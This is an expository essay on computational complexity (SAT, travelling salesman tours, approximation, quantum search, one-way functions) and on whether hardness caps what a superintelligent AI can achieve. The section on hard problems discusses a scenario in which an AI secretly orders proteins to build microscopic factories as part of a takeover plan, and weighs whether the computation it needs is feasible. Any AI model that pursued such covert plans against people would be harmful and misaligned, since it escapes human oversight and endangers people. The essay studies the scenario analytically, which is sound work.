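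A *reduction* is a polynomial-time translation of one problem's instances into another's that preserves the answers. Suppose 50 radio transmitters share four frequencies, and 120 pairs are too close together to use the same one. Malik and Zhang (2009) describe a reduction that turns problems of this kind into SAT. Two variables record which of the four frequencies a transmitter uses. Each close pair needs four clauses, one for each frequency they must not share. If "both false" stands for the first frequency, the clause for that frequency requires at least one of the pair's four variables to be true. The resulting formula has 100 variables and 480 clauses, and it can be satisfied exactly when the frequencies can be assigned so that no close pair shares one.

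Any fast method for SAT would therefore also solve the frequency problem, so SAT is at least as hard. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is NP-complete by showing how to write the steps of any proof-checking program as a formula. Reducing SAT to another problem therefore proves that the other problem is NP-hard. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and its yes-or-no version is NP-complete.

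### How fast the work grows

The simplest way to solve a formula with $n$ variables is to try all $2^n$ assignments of true and false, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100 variables. The table shows how long $n^3$ and $2^n$ steps take at a billion steps a second.

| Variables | $n^3$ steps | $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00003 seconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.0002 seconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | 40 trillion years |

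A machine a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more variables in the same time.

Better methods need far fewer steps, even in the worst case. SAT remains NP-complete when each clause has three variables, a version called 3-SAT. In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a simple randomised method for 3-SAT. It starts with random values, then repeatedly picks any false clause and switches one of its three variables at random. If it hasn't succeeded after $3n$ switches, it starts again.

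Suppose the starting values differ from a particular solution in $d$ places. The solution makes the chosen clause true, so at least one of its three variables currently has the wrong value, and each switch has at least a one in three chance of moving closer. The theory of random walks then gives a chance of roughly $2^{-d}$ of reaching the solution. Each variable starts out right half the time, so the average chance is about

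$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^n.$$

For 100 variables, this means about $3 \times 10^{12}$ attempts, ignoring polynomial factors. If every attempt fails, the formula probably has no solution, but the method can't prove it.

### Proved and conjectured limits

Mathematicians have proved some limits on computation outright. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program $H$ existed, someone could write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, $D$ runs forever, and if not, $D$ stops. Given its own text, $D$ would therefore stop if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so $H$ cannot exist. Problems like this are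 called *undecidable*, and no computer can solve them in general, however much time or memory it has.

Other problems are solvable but certainly need exponential time. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess generalised to an $n$-by-$n$ board, where the task is to decide whether a player can force a win from a given position. Their theorem doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because an 8-by-8 board has a fixed number of positions.

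Nobody has proved anything comparable for NP-complete problems. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. If one did, every problem in NP would too, because each can be reduced to it in polynomial time.

The *exponential time hypothesis* is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It states that, for some constant $c$ above 1, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables in fewer than about $c^n$ steps. P ≠ NP alone doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, which at a billion steps a second would solve any formula with 100 variables in about five hours. Even the exponential time hypothesis doesn't determine how long a formula of a given size would take, because $c$ could be very close to 1. If $c$ were 1.0000001, $c^n$ would be only 1.1 for a million variables.

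### What P ≠ NP would rule out

If P ≠ NP, no agent can follow a deterministic procedure that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size.

The restriction implied by NP-hardness applies to a single procedure that must work for every instance, however large, so "no intelligence can solve it" overstates the result. As the online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, someone might still solve a particular instance by exploiting a regularity in it, or avoid having to solve it at all. No single instance can be NP-hard, because for any formula there is a short program that immediately prints the right answer, although identifying that program may take a lot of work.

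The sentence also covers only methods that give exact answers and make no random choices. P ≠ NP would not rule out a fast randomised method that was almost always right. Most researchers doubt that one exists, because they expect every polynomial-time randomised method to have a deterministic version that is not much slower.

Worst cases can also be much harder than typical ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method whose running time in the worst case grows with the square of the list's length. Quicksort still usually beats merge sort, which has a better worst-case guarantee. The square of a million is $10^{12}$, but Quicksort typically sorts a million items with a few tens of millions of comparisons. Even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP could still be easy on typical inputs. Cryptography depends on the further assumption that some of these problems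 are hard on typical inputs.

### Satisfiability in practice

Vardi traces most modern SAT solvers to work that Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam described in a 1958 report for the US National Security Agency. A modern solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the combination of choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. One clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that the solvers routinely handle instances with millions of variables and clauses.

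Solvers have also settled questions in pure mathematics. Suppose we want to colour each whole number from 1 to $N$ red or green, so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. *How Hard Really Is SAT* (2016) describes the translation into SAT. Each number gets a variable, and each triple gets two clauses, one to stop it being all red and one to stop it being all green. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that no such colouring exists for $N = 7{,}825$. There are about $10^{2355}$ ways to colour the numbers, too many to check one by one.

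Competitions give a better idea of how often solvers fail. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-processor program solved 327 of 400 instances within 5,000 seconds each. Programs had to support every answer of "no solution" with a proof that a separate program could check. The organisers look for challenging instances, so everyday success rates may be higher.

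The 2026 results suggest that adding hardware soon stops helping much. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), the winning single-processor program solved 276 instances within 5,000 seconds each. The parallel program Mallob solved 300 with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The larger machine solved one more instance with five times the total processor time, though it may have lost some of that time coordinating so many cores.

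Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, measured how solving time grows with $K$ on industrial formulas that test whether a circuit can go wrong within $K$ steps. They timed a solver, with some of its features turned off, on 766 families of these formulas for every $K$ from 1 to 100. Time grew linearly in 333 families, faster but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fitted none of these patterns. Tests up to $K = 100$ can't establish how time grows in the long run, but they show that formulas from the same source can behave very differently.

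It is hard to tell in advance which formulas will be easy. Zhang and colleagues tested several popular explanations, including how strongly a formula's variables form clusters, and found that none separated the linear families from the exponential ones. They had more success with an idea from Singh and colleagues, who suggest that a solver works through a formula in chunks and carries forward a summary of what it has learned. Singh and colleagues proved that when suitable short summaries exist, a short proof also exists and an idealised solver can find it in polynomial time. In the exponential families, the summaries that Zhang and colleagues sampled grew exponentially.

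Ordinary solvers fail on some formulas that people find easy. For example, 101 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 100 holes, but a SAT solver of the usual type has to prove this using a restricted kind of logical step. Mathematicians have proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. This limit applies only to that method. A program that recognises that the pigeons are interchangeable can avoid most of the work, and the winning program in 2026 combined a standard solver with a tool that looks for such symmetries.

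### Long tours

A laptop checking a billion tours a second would take about 800 years to check all $21!/2$, or $2.6 \times 10^{19}$, tours of 22 cities. That is close to the 1,000 years that a newspaper claimed a laptop would need to find the best route, as quoted in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. But researchers had already solved a 67-city instance in 1975 without checking every tour, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the exact solution of an 85,900-city instance from chip design, computed in 2005 and 2006.

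To prove that a tour is the shortest, the researchers start with an easier problem, in which each connection can take any value from 0 to 1 and the values at each stop must add up to 2. A computer can quickly find the shortest solution to this problem. Every tour also meets these conditions, so the length of that solution is a lower bound on the length of any tour. The researchers then raise the bound by adding conditions that every tour meets but the current solution doesn't. When this stops helping, they split the problem into tours that use a certain connection and tours that don't. Once the bound in every part reaches the length of a known tour, that tour must be the shortest.

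The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives the total processor time for five large road-map instances.

| Stops | Solved | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the US | 2016 | 231 years |
| 49,687 pubs in the UK | 2018 | 250 years |
| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 97 years |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 2024 | 43 years |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 44 years |

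The Korean instance has 65% more stops than the British one but took less than a fifth of the time to solve. The team chose more carefully where to split the problem, which reduced the number of subproblems from 557,271 to 2,121, though they say they may also have been lucky. They found the best Korean tour within about a day but needed more than two months to prove that no shorter tour existed.

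The number of stops is a poor guide to difficulty. According to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*, computing a shortest tour of 109,399 stars took only 128 days of processor time, and the British pubs were much harder. The team has also solved an instance with 119,614 stars, but 10,215 of them lie on a distant outer sphere, so it is really two separate problems.

For larger instances, researchers settle for tours that are provably close to the shortest. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 towns and other places. The best known tour, from October 2025, is about 7.5 million km long and at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. It is 44 metres shorter than the previous record and about 3,500 km longer than the lower bound. That bound dates from 2007 and may be too low, so nobody knows how much of the gap a better tour could remove. The University of Waterloo's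 *3D Star TSPs* includes a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is within 0.38% of the shortest.

### Limits on approximation

Guaranteeing a nearly optimal answer can be as hard as guaranteeing the best one. Suppose we want to know whether 1,000 cities have a round trip that uses only existing roads and visits each city once. This question is NP-complete. We assign a distance of 1 to every pair of cities joined by a road, and a distance of a million to every other pair. A trip that uses only roads then has length 1,000, while any other trip is longer than a million. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the shortest tour would therefore answer the question.

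This argument needs distances that break the rule that a detour is never shorter than going direct. When distances follow the rule, a polynomial-time method from the 1970s always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. In 2013 Marek Karpinski, Michael Lampis and Richard Schmied proved that, even with such distances, guaranteeing a tour within 0.8% of the shortest is NP-hard. The world tour is much closer than that, but it is a single instance, and the theorem concerns methods that must work for every set of distances that follows the rule.

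In *maximum 3-satisfiability*, the aim is to make as many clauses true as possible. If each clause has three different variables, random values make a clause false only when all three are wrong for it, which happens one time in eight. Random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. A simple deterministic method always does at least as well as this average. It sets the variables one at a time, choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of true clauses if the remaining variables are set randomly.

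Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of the clauses above 7/8, even when all the clauses can be true together. His reduction turns formulas that have a solution into others that have one, and formulas without a solution into ones where no choice of values satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. An algorithm that satisfied 88% of the clauses in every formula with a solution would therefore reveal whether the original formula had one. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can offer that guarantee, although the simplest method already achieves 87.5%.

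Other NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate. One example is choosing the most valuable items a hiker can pack within a weight limit. Polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a total value within any fixed percentage above zero of the best possible, such as 1%.

### Quantum search

A quantum computer can search $N$ unstructured possibilities in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. For a formula with 100 variables, this reduces $2^{100}$ steps to about $2^{50}$. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about two weeks instead of 40 trillion years. But for a formula with 200 variables, the quantum search would take about $2^{100}$ steps.

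Charles Bennett and colleagues proved that no quantum algorithm can achieve more than a quadratic speedup if all it can do is test candidate solutions to a logical formula. An algorithm that also examines the formula itself might do better, so their theorem doesn't prove that NP-hard problems are difficult for quantum computers. Still, nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. Quantum computers could factor large numbers quickly, but few researchers think factoring is NP-hard.

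Using a formula's structure can help more than quantum search. For 100 variables, Schöning's method needs about $3 \times 10^{12}$ attempts on an ordinary computer, while quantum search over all assignments needs about $10^{15}$ steps. A quantum computer could combine the two by searching over Schöning's random attempts, reducing the number needed to about 2 million. For 1,000 variables, the combined method would still need about $3 \times 10^{62}$ attempts.

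## Whether computational hardness limits an intelligent agent

If the work needed to solve important problems grows exponentially with their size, a mind far more capable than ours might achieve only slightly more than we do. Several writers have argued this way, usually assuming P ≠ NP, but draw different conclusions.

The novelist Ramez Naam used the idea to argue against an *intelligence explosion*, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. His example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still struggle to simulate molecules, because the work required by even their fastest and least accurate methods grows with the square of the problem's size. Naam expected designing minds to be at least as hard as simulating molecules.

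Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers to solve. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, inferred that people who can push back this limit need not worry about finding work, at least for now.

Hoel's essay for The Intrinsic Perspective gives P ≠ NP as one reason why real problems rarely have hidden shortcuts. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that if P ≠ NP, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better approximations will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

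### Naam's model

Naam concluded that if designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Readers noticed a mistake in this calculation. Let the team's intelligence be 1, and let a mind of intelligence $I$ do $I$ units of design work in a fixed time. Naam's figure follows if $w$ units of work produce a mind of intelligence $\sqrt{w}$. The AI would then do 2 units and produce a mind of intelligence 1.41, about 71% of its own. But under that rule the team could only have produced a mind of intelligence 1, and the AI they produced has intelligence 2. To match that result, $w$ units must produce a mind of intelligence $2\sqrt{w}$. The AI's successor then has an intelligence of 2.83, which is 41% higher than the AI's own.

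The correction affects Naam's figure more than his conclusion. In a second post, he described a reader's calculations of how intelligence would grow if each AI designed the next. In nearly every case where difficulty rose faster than intelligence, growth levelled off. The middle column below shows this levelling off under the corrected rule.

| Generation | Each AI starts from scratch | Each AI builds on earlier work |
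|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| Limit | 4 | None |

In the right-hand column, each AI adds its work to that of its predecessors. Difficulty still rises with the square of intelligence, but growth never stops, and the gain per generation approaches 2.

More hardware also raises the limit. If every generation in the middle column had twice the computing power, the limit would be 8 instead of 4. Extra hardware helps less when difficulty grows exponentially. If each extra unit of intelligence doubled the work, the limit would again be 4 with the original computing power, but doubling that power would raise it only to about 5.4.

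In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam's posts and objects that an intelligence explosion doesn't have to continue forever to matter, because it could level off far above human ability. An AI could also copy itself easily, so it would never need to create a less intelligent successor.

The model can't show which column is closer to the truth, because nobody knows how quickly the difficulty of designing minds rises. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying quantities that nobody knows precisely.

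### The argument in steps

Gwern fills in the steps between hard problems and unimpressive machines:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly larger rewards.
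5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.

Gwern accepts that these premises would imply that AI can't change much, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

### What agents need to solve

NP-hardness concerns exact methods that must work for every instance. Most agents have an easier task, because they can accept a good approximation or a method that occasionally fails, and they can specialise in the instances they meet. For example, Gwern cites a 2012 report by Jussi Rintanen, whose program translated planning problems into SAT. For one problem about satellites, the formula had nearly 20 million variables, and the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

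An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its position.

*10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or human abilities. One reader suggested that the number of combinations to search might still be a soft limit on intelligence. The author replied that anyone who tried processor designs at random would face the same explosion of combinations, yet people designed processors, which evolution hadn't produced in billions of years. This example shows that a task can be manageable even when it has an enormous number of possible solutions, but not how common such tasks are, because the designs we know about are the ones people managed to finish.

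Myhrvold's own examples also count against his argument. He mentions that machines already play chess and Go at superhuman levels. Both games, when generalised to boards of any size, are at least as hard as any problem in NP, as Gwern points out for Go. A machine can beat people at them without working out the result of perfect play from every position.

### How much further a better agent gets

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers, so we can't infer from it how the two differ. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

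How much an agent gains from more computing power depends on how the work grows with the size of the problem. The table shows the gain from a million times as much computing.

| Work grows as | Largest instance it can solve |
|---|---|
| $N^2$ | 1,000 times larger |
| $N^3$ | 100 times larger |
| $N^4$ | 32 times larger |
| $2^N$ | Larger by 20 |

Only the last row fits the premise that better agents solve slightly larger instances. Naam's own example of quadratic growth belongs in the first row.

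Even when the work grows exponentially, a better method can help more than better hardware, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim. With $10^{15}$ steps, trying every assignment solves a SAT formula with about 50 variables. Schöning's method needs only about $(4/3)^N$ attempts when each clause has three variables, so the same number of attempts covers about 120 variables. The better method therefore adds about 70 variables, while trying every assignment on a million times more hardware adds about 20. P ≠ NP allows faster exponential methods and better approximations, but someone has to think of them.

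Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem, but can rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. At most, this shows that both versions can eventually solve the same problems, but the new version may solve them much faster. Likewise, a programmer who writes a chess engine could in principle work through its calculations by hand, but too slowly to win a timed game.

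A related argument is that people could understand anything an AI can, because any general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Gwern replies that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. If a person needed a million times as long as an AI to follow its reasoning, they would take 114 years to follow an hour of it.

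### When small advantages matter

In chess, a moderate advantage in each game can make the result of a match almost certain. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the engine Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94.$$

If there are no draws and each game is independent, Komodo has a 99.8% chance of winning at least three games out of five. (The comparison is rough, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing each other.)

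Gwern argues that any long series of actions can magnify small differences in this way. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps succeeds 37% of the time, while one that does so on 0.1% succeeds 90% of the time.

The effect of extra ability also depends on how hard the task already is for the agent. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* suggests that the chance of success at a task follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective computing power rises. On one such curve, the odds of success rise in proportion to computing power. A thousand times more computing power then raises a 1% chance of success to 91%, but adds less than one percentage point to a 99% chance.

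The same is true of commercial rewards. If a shipping company's profit is 3% of its revenue, a better route planner that cuts costs by 1% of revenue raises profit by a third. But if its routes are already within 0.05% of the shortest possible, even perfect planning would hardly raise its profit.

Small gains can also add up over time. An investor who earns 6% a year for 50 years ends up with about 60% more than one who earns 5%.

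Gwern also questions the inference from a limit on one AI to a limit on all AIs together. A Go champion needs at least 15 years of training, while anyone with a copy of AlphaZero and enough hardware can run another player of the same strength. Complexity theory doesn't limit the number of copies. A million copies working together on one exponential search could handle only about 20 more variables than one copy could, but they could do a million separate jobs.

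Comparing human and cat brains gives some evidence that added intelligence can have large effects despite diminishing returns. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. Gwern thinks each added neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet. Neuron counts aren't the only difference, since humans also have hands, language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. The comparison also doesn't predict what the next increase in intelligence would bring.

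### Problems that remain hard

A complexity theorist who discussed the essay with Gwern online accepted most of these caveats, including the difference between worst and average cases. But he pointed out that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. For example, he thought that even a superintelligence that turned the whole galaxy into a quantum computer might be unable to work out who should win from a random Go position, and by how much, or to predict how the world will respond to a political manoeuvre.

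Gwern replied that random Go positions don't arise naturally, and that an agent can often control a system it can't predict. Such control requires continued access to the system (see the section on chaos). The theorist also suggested that designing intelligence might itself be one of the hard problems. If people took 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, the AI might need another 100 years to double its own ability, even with far more computing power. Naam would then be right about the speed of improvement, but the theorist raised this only as a possibility.

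titotal has given a more concrete example, from computational physics. Semiconductors have a *band gap*, a range of energies that their electrons can't have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. In principle, physicists can calculate it from Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Because the electrons all affect one another, an exact calculation has to consider every combination of their positions. With 10 points along each dimension of space, one electron has 1,000 possible positions. The 28 electrons in the smallest unit of table salt have $1{,}000^{28}$, or $10^{84}$, combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

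Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compares the rough times that two of them, known as LDA and GW, would take on a 128-core supercomputer.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, so they are formally efficient, but they can still be impractical for large systems. They are also inexact. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, the best version of GW was wrong by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an error below 1% for every material.

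titotal applied this lesson to a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI secretly orders custom proteins and uses them to build microscopic factories. titotal put the chance that at least one step of this plan is beyond practical computation at over 99%, while describing the judgements about individual steps as guesses. The AI would then have to experiment, which takes time, allows mistakes and might alert people to the plan.

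titotal wrote that if one step of the plan can't be computed, neither can the whole plan. The author of *10 quick takes about AGI* calls such claims misleading, because an agent may find another way to achieve the same thing. The author also expects a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do, and notes that machine learning has already reduced the number needed in drug and materials research. But a reader replied that people often imagine a superintelligence succeeding at the first attempt, and titotal's argument counts against that.

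An experiment can also replace a calculation. Someone who makes a crystal and measures its band gap doesn't have to calculate it. Physicists already combine the two methods, using rough simulations to rule out most candidate materials and then making the few that remain. titotal has shown that exact simulation is not yet feasible, but the number of experiments a much better scientist would need is still unknown. titotal also doesn't claim that every plan for taking over the world would fail because exact simulation is infeasible.

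### Protein structure

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A chain of 100 links, each with three possible positions, has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ arrangements. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the arrangement with the lowest energy is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain lies on a cubic grid. Naam mentioned protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty.

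The AI system AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the structures of many natural proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. According to *Introductory Notes* (2026), in the journal *Dædalus*, AlphaFold learned patterns from data instead of simulating the physics, and its developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

Neither AlphaFold nor nature solves an NP-hard problem in general. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) surveyed physical processes, including protein folding, that might solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and didn't believe that any would. Natural proteins are a special group because evolution tends to remove chains that fold unreliably, which are usually useless to the organism. AlphaFold could learn the regularities of the proteins that remained.

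This is strong evidence against inferring that the cases that matter are difficult because the general problem is hard. It also supports part of titotal's case, since AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring in laboratories. Designing a working microscopic machine is a different problem because it requires predicting how proteins move and interact with everything around them.

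### Mathematics as a test

Myhrvold's claim about mathematicians is easier to test now than when he made it in 2018. Boston Review reports that AI systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These results are only indirect evidence of research ability, because the organisers choose problems that have known solutions and that a talented student can solve within hours.

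These results don't contradict the theorems Myhrvold relied on. No program can determine the truth of every mathematical statement, and some solvable problems will always take too long. But human mathematicians face the same limits, so the theorems don't guarantee that people will keep an advantage. If machines can choose good questions and prove the answers without help, they too will always have hard problems to work on.

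Boston Review also describes an overly optimistic syllogism about AI: AI mastered Go, Go and mathematics are both games, and therefore AI will "solve" mathematics. The conclusion doesn't follow, because winning at Go requires only playing better than the opponent, while a famous conjecture may have no short proof, however good the mathematician.

Myhrvold also makes an argument that doesn't depend on complexity theory. NASA once employed people to do calculations by hand. It now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it ever did human calculators, because cheaper computing created demand for new kinds of work. Whether this pattern continues depends on how much of the new work machines can do themselves.

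### The limit that survives

Hardness can still limit what an agent achieves at a particular task. The table compares some hard tasks with easier ones that might serve an agent just as well.

| Hard task | Easier task that may be enough |
|---|---|
| Work out the result of perfect play from any Go position | Beat the best human players |
| Find the shortest tour of two million places | Find a tour within 1% of the shortest |
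| Calculate any material's band gap to within 1% | Find and test one material with a suitable band gap |
| Find the lowest-energy fold of any chain | Predict the structures of natural proteins |

If no easier task will do, and the instances the agent faces really are hard, more intelligence may help very little. A plan that must work the first time, without experiments, is more likely to meet these conditions than one that allows corrections.

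Gwern accepts that complexity theory shows that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. Gwern says that setting a tighter limit would require working out how an AI's computing power and methods affect its performance on a range of real tasks, what other resources it could obtain, and what economic, military or social consequences would follow. *10 quick takes about AGI* also predicts that some hard problems will defeat even a superintelligence, such as those in cryptography, which people choose for their difficulty.

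## Cryptography: problems built to be hard

Cryptography is a better example than route planning of a problem that more intelligence may not solve, because a cryptographer chooses the problem an opponent will face and can choose it for its difficulty. A courier has to visit whatever addresses come in, and these may make an easy route.

NP-hardness isn't enough to make encryption secure. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but an encrypted message has to resist attack with almost every key. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a scheme based on the NP-complete problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. This is easy if each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, as in 2, 3, 7, 14. The recipient starts with a list of this kind and disguises it with a secret multiplication. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a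 fast way to undo the disguise. The general problem is still NP-complete, but the scheme used only a special group of its instances.

The difficulty of factoring also depends on how the number is chosen. Two-thirds of whole numbers are divisible by 2 or 3, so a random number usually has a factor that is easy to find. Cryptographers instead multiply two large random primes, because nobody knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

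### One-way functions

A function $f$ is *one-way* if a computer can calculate $f(x)$ in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time method can reverse it on more than a tiny fraction of random inputs. To make this exact, suppose someone picks a random string $x$ of $n$ bits and gives $f(x)$ to a method $A$, which may make random choices. $A$ succeeds if it finds any string that $f$ turns into the same value. The function is one-way if, for every polynomial-time $A$ and every power $c$,

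$$P\left[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\right] < \frac{1}{n^c}$$

once $n$ is large enough.

To make the recipe on the door of the 40-digit safe, the owner could use an ordinary cipher to encrypt a well-known sentence, with the code as the key, and print the result. The most widely used cipher of this type, AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), works in rounds. Each round replaces every byte (8 bits) with another from a fixed table, then moves and mixes the bytes and adds part of the key. After two rounds, every byte depends on every byte of the input. AES has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the length of the key. Anyone with the key can undo the rounds one at a time. For someone who has only the sentence and its encrypted form, no known method of finding the key is much faster than trying every possible key.

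If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, gives a short argument that P = NP would let a computer reverse any function it can calculate in polynomial time. Suppose P = NP and the burglar wants an $x$ with $f(x) = y$. He asks whether any such $x$ begins with 1. This question is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed $x$ by calculating $f(x)$, so he gets a fast answer. If the answer is no, the first bit must be 0. He then asks about the second bit, and so on. For the 40-digit code, 133 questions are enough.

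"Fast" here means only polynomial time. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently someone could solve the problems in practice. If the method took $n^{100}$ steps, a 133-bit code would need about $10^{212}$ steps, while trying every code would take only about $10^{40}$.

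Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist.

### Five possible worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, given what mathematicians have proved. He illustrated them with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

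| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | Some instances of NP problems are hard, but typical ones are easy | Grouse needs a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical instances, but there are no one-way functions | Grouse can stump Gauss, but doesn't know the answer either |
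| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Grouse picks an answer first and sets a problem to match |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Grouse and a favourite student can agree on a problem and its answer while Gauss listens |

*Public-key cryptography* lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Minicrypt has ordinary ciphers and digital signatures but no public-key cryptography, so people there must already share a secret before they can talk privately.

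Cryptography needs more than typical hardness. In Pessiland, problems are typically hard, but there are no one-way functions. Suppose Grouse had a program there that used random bits to produce hard problems along with their answers. Computing the problem from the bits is easy, so without one-way functions, Gauss could work back from the problem to the bits and run the program himself to get the answer.

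Even in Heuristica, a long project could become infeasible, because the time to solve a problem may depend on how long someone took to think it up. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes an hour to think up and two hours to solve, the second takes three hours to reach and may take six to solve. The eleventh would take almost seven years to reach.

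Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, because nobody had broken the public-key system RSA, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

### Missing information and missing computation

A *one-time pad* hides a whole message by adding a random key of the same length, as the safe's owner did when she hid the last digit of her code with two notes. If the code is 4827 and the key is 9156, she adds them digit by digit, drops any tens, and writes down 3973. Every other code has exactly one key that would produce the same note, so a burglar who finds the note learns nothing about the code. By the data processing inequality, no amount of computation can change that.

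This guarantee requires a truly random key that is at least as long as the message and never reused. If the owner hides two codes with the same key, the burglar can subtract one note from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two codes.

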